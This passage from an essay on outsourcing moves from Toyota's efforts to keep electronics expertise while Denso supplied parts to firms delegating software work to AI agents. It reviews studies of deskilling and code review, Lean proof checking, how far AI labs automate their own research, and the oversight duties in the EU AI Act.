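Toyota was selective about which components it made. Between 1984 and 1993 it sharply reduced the share of antilock brake and traction control systems it bought from Denso, but Denso remained its only supplier of alternators and starters. In 1997 Denso still supplied half of Toyota's electronic components.

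Toyota's engineers said they used to ask Denso naive questions and that discussions had improved since they began learning the technology. But Denso's managers told Ahmadjian and Lincoln that Toyota was learning current electronics while Denso was developing future generations. Both sides had reasons to make these claims. There are no figures on whether Denso's prices fell or its parts improved, so the evidence that Toyota learned electronics is much stronger than the evidence that this made it a better buyer.

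Engineers at Toyota's Hirose plant said in 1997 that Toyota might scale down or close some of its electronics production once it had mastered the technology, because Denso was cheaper and more flexible. In 2018, Toyota and Denso announced plans to move Toyota's production of electronic components to Denso and, from 2022, the development work for mass production (Toyota 2018). They wanted to end duplicated work and free people for other projects. Denso took over the Hirose plant on 1 April 2020.

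In Fine and Whitney's terms, Toyota had gone from depending on Denso for knowledge to depending on it mostly for capacity. Both companies also did advanced development, which the plan did not cover, so some of Toyota's engineers could presumably keep practising.

The plant's last years also illustrate Fine and Whitney's warning about internal suppliers. In Toyota Times' *To an all-new "Hirose"* (2020), Kazuhiro Takegahara, one of the plant's union officials, said that working with Denso had made staff question whether they had been ahead of it. At Toyota, he said, they had not feared for their jobs when something went wrong, whereas Denso's staff knew that a single defective part could lose them an order.

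Few buyers could afford to copy Toyota. It paid for a factory and about three decades of partly duplicated work on a technology that its engineers expected to grow from 10 to 30 percent of the cost of a car. The same effort would make no sense for a part that accounts for 1 percent of the cost.

### Building the machines instead of the parts

Japanese manufacturers also learned about parts by building machinery for their own factories. Fine and Whitney found that the most successful Japanese carmakers designed and made as little as 30 percent of their components, but built much of their key production equipment and wrote much of their design software. American firms tended to do the opposite. A Japanese engineer explained that "you learn by trying, not by buying", while the American attitude was that a carmaker's business was cars, not robots.

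A firm that builds its own machines knows what they can do, so its designers can draw parts that the factory can easily make. It also maintains those machines better, and it is better at buying the ones it doesn't build because it can specify them and judge the price. Equipment makers lay off many people in recessions, so a customer that relies on them can lose access to the only engineers who know how its machines work.

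A firm that has stopped making a part can probably maintain its knowledge of suppliers' production methods and costs by building production equipment. A carmaker that designs its own welding robots can estimate how long a supplier needs to weld a seat frame, so it can evaluate bids and help a supplier whose factory is in trouble. Designing the robots does not teach it how brake fluid behaves when hot.

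Keeping component knowledge without producing the components can be expensive. Toshiba's semiconductor business had about ten times as many experts in lithography, the printing of circuits on chips, as an American business of similar size. It also built its own advanced machines for research before comparable ones were on sale.

Fine and Whitney called the contrast between the countries a broad generalization with exceptions, and they did not check whether firms that built equipment bought better or cheaper parts. Japanese chip makers lost most of the memory market over the following decade, so knowledge of machines was not enough to keep a firm ahead.

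### Prototypes, test rigs, teardowns and visits

Most bought parts don't justify a production line or a robot workshop. Firms have cheaper ways to stay in touch with them.

| Method | Buyer's skills it helps to keep | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building prototypes | Writing specifications, judging designs, helping a supplier fix a fault | A workshop and full-time engineers | BMW's own account of its battery cells |
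| Running test rigs | Checking parts, finding out why they fail | A rig for each kind of part, and people to run it | Strong for faults that somebody thought to look for |
| Taking products apart (teardown) | Estimating costs, suggesting improvements | The products and a few weeks of engineers' time | Common practice, but little research on its effects |
| Exchanging engineers with suppliers | Writing specifications, evaluating and improving bids | Salaries and travel, and some risk of leaks | Takeishi's regression, which linked visits to better parts |

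Engineers who build a prototype have to make every decision that a specification can leave vague, and they quickly find out when one was wrong. They learn less about production, because a skilled technician can make ten good examples of a part that a factory can't make reliably by the thousand. For this reason, BMW needed a pilot plant as well as its laboratory.

A test rig is most useful when engineers go beyond the acceptance test, which normally stops once the part has passed, and increase the load until the part breaks. They then also learn what breaks first and how much margin there was, which helps them write the next specification. A buyer that leaves all its testing to suppliers may never learn this.

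In a teardown, engineers buy a competitor's product, take it apart, weigh the pieces and identify the materials. They work out how the manufacturer probably made each piece and what it cost. They can also compare two suppliers' versions of the same part. If one bracket needs four pressings and the other needs two, the buyer can ask the first supplier why. The pieces don't show why the designers rejected other solutions, though, and software is very hard to read from a finished part. Teardowns also lag behind the technology because they only cover products already on sale.

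Talking with the people who make a part can fill some of these gaps. Japanese firms often lend engineers to their customers and suppliers, partly because mid-career hiring was traditionally difficult in Japan. Suppliers also learn from buyers in these exchanges. Takeishi heard that some suppliers deliberately passed technical information from one carmaker to another, so what a buyer teaches its supplier may also reach its competitors.

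A supplier can also stop sending engineers, which leaves a buyer that relied only on their visits with nobody to ask. Toyota set up an electronics course for its own engineers, which university professors and Denso engineers taught at first. Denso sent six engineers in 1994 and none in 1995, as relations between the companies worsened. By then Toyota had its own plant and its own electrical engineers, and one of its managers said it had graduated from "the Denso phase".

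## What this implies for firms that delegate to AI

A firm that gives work to an AI system depends on a supplier that may know more about the work than the firm's own staff, much as Toyota depended on Denso. The firm still has to specify the work, check it and get mistakes corrected. Software maintenance is a useful example because many firms already delegate it. It means fixing faults in a program and changing it as rules and equipment change. An AI coding agent can read a program, edit it, run the tests and submit the result for approval.

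An AI agent is easier to work with than Denso in some ways. It answers in seconds, it will redo a job as often as the firm asks, and the firm can give the same job to a competing model. But it has no future orders to lose, so the threat of penalties can't make it careful.

### Nine skills for a payroll program

Suppose an AI maintains a firm's payroll program. The table suggests what the staff would still have to know for each of the nine skills on Fine and Whitney's list.

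| What the buyer can do | What staff would have to know about the payroll program |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify qualified bidders | Which AI systems can handle a program of this size, age and language |
| 2. Write a competent specification | What the program must do, including rules that nobody has written down, and what must not change |
| 3. Evaluate bids | Whether the agent's plan touches the right parts of the program, and what could go wrong |
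| 4. Verify that the item meets the specification | Which tests would expose an error, and which cases the tests leave out |
| 5. Improve the bid | Whether a simpler change would do the same job |
| 6. Help the supplier technically | Why the program fails, well enough to point the agent to the cause |
| 7. Help the supplier operationally | Which files, test data and permissions the agent needs, and which it should not have |
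| 8. Improve the item after receipt | How to edit the agent's code by hand without breaking it |
| 9. Make it in-house | All of this, with enough programmers to keep the system running without AI |

AI makes the first skill easier. The firm can take 50 faults that its programmers fixed last year, give several AI systems the program as it stood before each fix, and count how many faults each system repairs. No gearbox maker would build 50 trial gearboxes for a customer. The firm still needs a record of the old faults and someone who can recognize a good repair.

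The firm still has to specify what its software should do. A payroll clerk may know that the firm calculates holiday pay in an unusual way for staff who go from part-time to full-time in the middle of a month. An agent that doesn't know the rule might ask about it, but it might also choose a reasonable rule of its own and write code that runs without errors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of 13 junior developers, suggests that people will still need one another for this sort of knowledge. In 12 of the 13 interviews, AI had replaced senior colleagues for questions about syntax and choice of library. The juniors still went to their seniors about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture.

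Payroll also has faults that a test at delivery would miss. If an agent breaks the year-end tax summary in February, nobody may notice until the following January. A wrong rule for rounding overtime can go unnoticed for years because the payslips look right.

A firm that finds a fault can often do without the fifth and sixth skills by telling the agent to try again, until it reaches a fault the agent can't fix. One developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could verify how it behaved but not the code underneath. This developer had the fourth skill without the sixth, and depended on the AI for knowledge. A payroll department whose programmers could make the repairs themselves, given time, depends on AI only for capacity, but this will remain true only if the programmers keep a skill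 they no longer use much.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are the best-studied case of people working without AI after getting used to it. They look through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

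Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI software at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The study did not assign patients at random, so the season may have affected the result, or doctors may have examined different kinds of patients without the software after it was introduced.

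Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
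|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Once it was off, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so the trial found no loss of skill and no lasting gain.

The results of the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish study found an odds ratio of 0.69 (plausible range 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A ratio of 0.8 fits both results and would lower a doctor's detection rate from 28 percent to about 24 percent. This comparison is rough because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps by size.

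The Norwegian trial was also a fairly mild test of forgetting. Its experienced doctors did about 180 examinations each with the software, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The engineer who told Takeishi about his colleagues' fading knowledge thought the loss had taken a few years, and neither study lasted that long.

### Learning to code with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were trying to learn a new skill, whereas the endoscopists already had the skill they might lose. They recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write both programs correctly. Everyone then took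 a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts.

Developers who used AI scored 17 percent lower on the quiz and did not finish the task significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. The researchers also watched every screen recording and sorted those who had it into six groups by how they used AI.

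| How the developers used AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone and gradually handed the work over | 22 minutes | 35% |
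| Had it repeatedly fix their errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

Only a handful of people fall into each pattern. They also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Participants were told to work as fast as possible, which encourages delegation. Still, the developers who kept sending their errors to the AI did worst on both time and learning, so they can hardly have been trading learning for speed.

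### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

People usually stay responsible for an agent's code by approving it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand code they have approved but not written. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game like tic-tac-toe. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that proposed edits to their files for them to approve. The rest had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it.

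Students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate games, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, even though they could review every edit and read a summary of it. Those who pasted in the task as their prompt or accepted edits automatically understood the least.

All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better because they started from a better program. When the researchers allowed for the quality of the first program, the students who had written their own code did better. A firm that needs one quick change may therefore lose nothing by delegating, but it starts the next change with less understanding than if it had done the work itself.

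Among the chatbot users, students with a stronger background in web programming built better games. Nearly all the agent users did well, but the weaker students still understood less of what they had delivered. A firm that judges its programmers by the code they submit could lose its ability to check that code without seeing any change in the output.

The study used one small task and an old model, GPT-4.1. Its participants were students earning extra credit, who have less reason to read carefully than someone responsible for a payroll. It also measured what they knew about their code, not whether they would catch a fault in it. Newer agents write better code, but that alone wouldn't make users understand it. Students understood more when the agent's code was simple, so a firm might gain by insisting on readable code even if more complicated code passes the same tests.

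Professional developers report similar problems. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks*, 89.8 percent of respondents always or often verified AI-generated code. They relied more on reading it (78.1 percent) than on automated tests (46.0 percent), so their checks depended mostly on their own understanding of the code. Yet 64.2 percent named reduced understanding of the code as a challenge, and the same share named loss of skills. One interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting AI code without adequate review, and others may have done the same without admitting it.

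Respondents to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), another survey of developers, thought they found and fixed about as many bugs with AI as without it. But they said they read less documentation, talked problems through with colleagues less often, spent less time stepping through programs line by line, and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. If these answers are accurate, developers are fixing about as many bugs while doing less of the work that taught them to understand bugs.

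AI can help with the reading too, but using it takes effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding code, AI assistance raised people's measured workload for both short and long programs. Participants described checking the AI's output against the code. Those who knew the programming language well read more efficiently on their own, but the AI added as much to their workload as to anyone else's. The extra effort may be worthwhile when it consists of checking, but an AI summary may not make review quicker.

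### Mathematics, where a machine does the checking

A firm whose employees are losing the skill to check AI's work could have a machine check it instead. Mathematicians have gone furthest with this approach. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, removes much of this difficulty by checking proofs.

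A person or an AI states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into a very detailed form, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from fixed rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stress that the kernel is the part people have to trust. The proof itself can come from anywhere. The mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon solved a problem that carried a $1,000 prize and said they had used ChatGPT to "vibe code" the Lean proof, letting the AI write it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, cites this in *Lean* (2026) as an example of what the language makes possible.

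Lean confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement means what they intended. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines subtraction so that any answer below zero becomes 0. So it accepts a proof that for any two natural numbers *a* and *b*, either *a* − *b* or *b* − *a* equals 0. With ordinary subtraction, this is false, since 5 − 3 is 2 and 3 − 5 is −2. Advanced theorems rest on long chains of definitions, where such a mismatch is much harder to spot.

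The same gap appears when the proof is about a program. In another talk, de Moura described how an AI converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. A natural meaning of "correct" here is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that left every file at its original size could also meet that definition. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which presumably rules that out, but a firm that relied on the theorem alone would need someone to notice that it doesn't guarantee smaller files.

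Formal proof therefore replaces most of the work of verifying the item, the fourth skill on Fine and Whitney's list, and makes the second skill, writing the specification, more important. To prove a payroll program correct, a firm would have to turn tax law and the clerk's unwritten rule into formal definitions, and only somebody who understood both the rules and the definitions could confirm that the translation was correct. That person would not have to write the proof, though. Formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, according to de Moura, and AI can explain it.

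A checked proof also doesn't show that its author understands it. The STOC 2027 program committee, which selects papers for a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must now include a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the conference publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Even with these rules, the list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years.

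A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and viewers can't interrupt with questions. Collins passed a harder test among gravitational-wave physicists without being able to do their calculations. But his kind of understanding may be what reviewers most need from an author once a machine has checked the proof. Someone who can explain why a result matters and which part is hard can probably also tell whether the formal statement is the right one.

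### How closely AI developers steer their own agents

AI developers know more about their agents' weaknesses than any customer does, so how much work they leave to agents is a useful guide for other firms. At Google, AI generated 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the autumn of 2025 and later 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review this code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute.

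Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and concluded that humans remained involved even where agents had automated parts of it. Later, in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google's Gemini models, described agents with more freedom. He said they controlled a share of the laboratory's computing budget and used it to run their own experiments for the next model. Faisal (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the size of that share.

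OpenAI's figures, also from November, show that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's own report gave 23 percent for March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to about 25 percent for writing the complex code that serves models to users. People still set the company's research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

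These decisions are mostly about what to ask for and whether to accept the result, so AI developers seem to be keeping the skills of a buyer while agents do more of the building. The figures don't show how well developers are keeping those skills, because a person who steers a change might have redesigned it or typed one sentence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly test scores for AI systems, can't show whether people's ability to oversee automated research is keeping up with its pace, and they proposed new measures for it.

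### Cheaper experts and fewer apprentices

AI can make it less expensive for a firm to keep people who understand delegated work. Toyota's engineers depended on Denso's willingness to talk to them, but a programmer can ask an AI about an old program at any time. *Technical Debt Risks* interviewed 20 developers, 19 of whom said they built up their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, and 15 did so partly by asking AI for explanations. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, AI seemed to help those with a medium understanding of the system complete tasks that similar people without AI failed. One expert with an AI might therefore look after several programs, so a firm could afford to keep knowledge it would otherwise give up completely.

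AI can also check work. STOC's *Experimental Program* describes how the 2026 conference offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini model, partly to find technical mistakes before submission. A firm can likewise have one model review code written by another.

Such checks are worth less when the models make the same mistakes, just as an engine control's second channel is worth less when it runs the same program as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of the faults in a program, and half of those are ones its model never recognizes. Two copies of the model will then let at least 5 percent through, and so will ten copies, whereas two independent reviewers would let through 1 percent.

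A mistake by one programmer usually stays in one firm. If thousands of firms use the same model, a mistake it makes with a date rule could appear in all their payrolls. But once somebody finds a shared mistake, everyone else knows what to look for.

Agents may also produce more than people can review. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 AI had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products, and that each engineer's output had risen eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. Suppose a team of five used to produce 100 changes a week and spent half an hour reviewing each, or 50 hours in all. Reviewing eight times as many would take 400 hours, twice the 200 hours the team works in a week.

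The team could review a random sample instead. If it finds no serious fault in 300 changes, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 have one. At 800 changes a week, there could still be up to eight with a serious fault. Scientists expect the same difficulty, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for research funders and policymakers.

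The supply of reviewers may also shrink, because people become good reviewers partly by doing simpler work, which agents now do. Most of the 13 juniors interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said that AI's lessons were much easier to forget than a mistake that had sent them searching for the answer. Some set themselves rules to guard against this, such as never using a function they didn't understand. If a firm has ten people who can judge code, loses 10% of them each year and trains nobody, it will have about six after five years.

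A firm that keeps in practice by making a tenth of its supply of a part in-house might raise the part's cost by only 2 percent, but doing this adds proportionally more work when the supplier is an AI. If a software repair takes five hours by hand and one hour with an agent, doing every tenth repair by hand raises the average time from 1 hour to 1.4, an increase of 40 percent.

Asking the AI to explain its work may be a quicker way to learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who had AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code took 23 percent longer than those who had it write everything, but scored more than twice as high on a quiz. Few people worked this way, so the result is only suggestive, but a firm could easily repeat the test on its own staff.

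### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes some of this competence a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies to design a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

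Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires firms and public bodies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act sets no measure of competence for overseers and doesn't require anyone to test it over time. Under Article 26, an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer and not notice when that person's judgement had declined. An endoscopist whose unaided detection rate had fallen from 28 to 22 percent would still hold the same qualifications.

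These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that maintains a payroll program would not normally count as high-risk. Under Article 4, which took effect in February 2025, all firms that use AI are expected to make sure their staff know enough about it, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to pass that task to governments.
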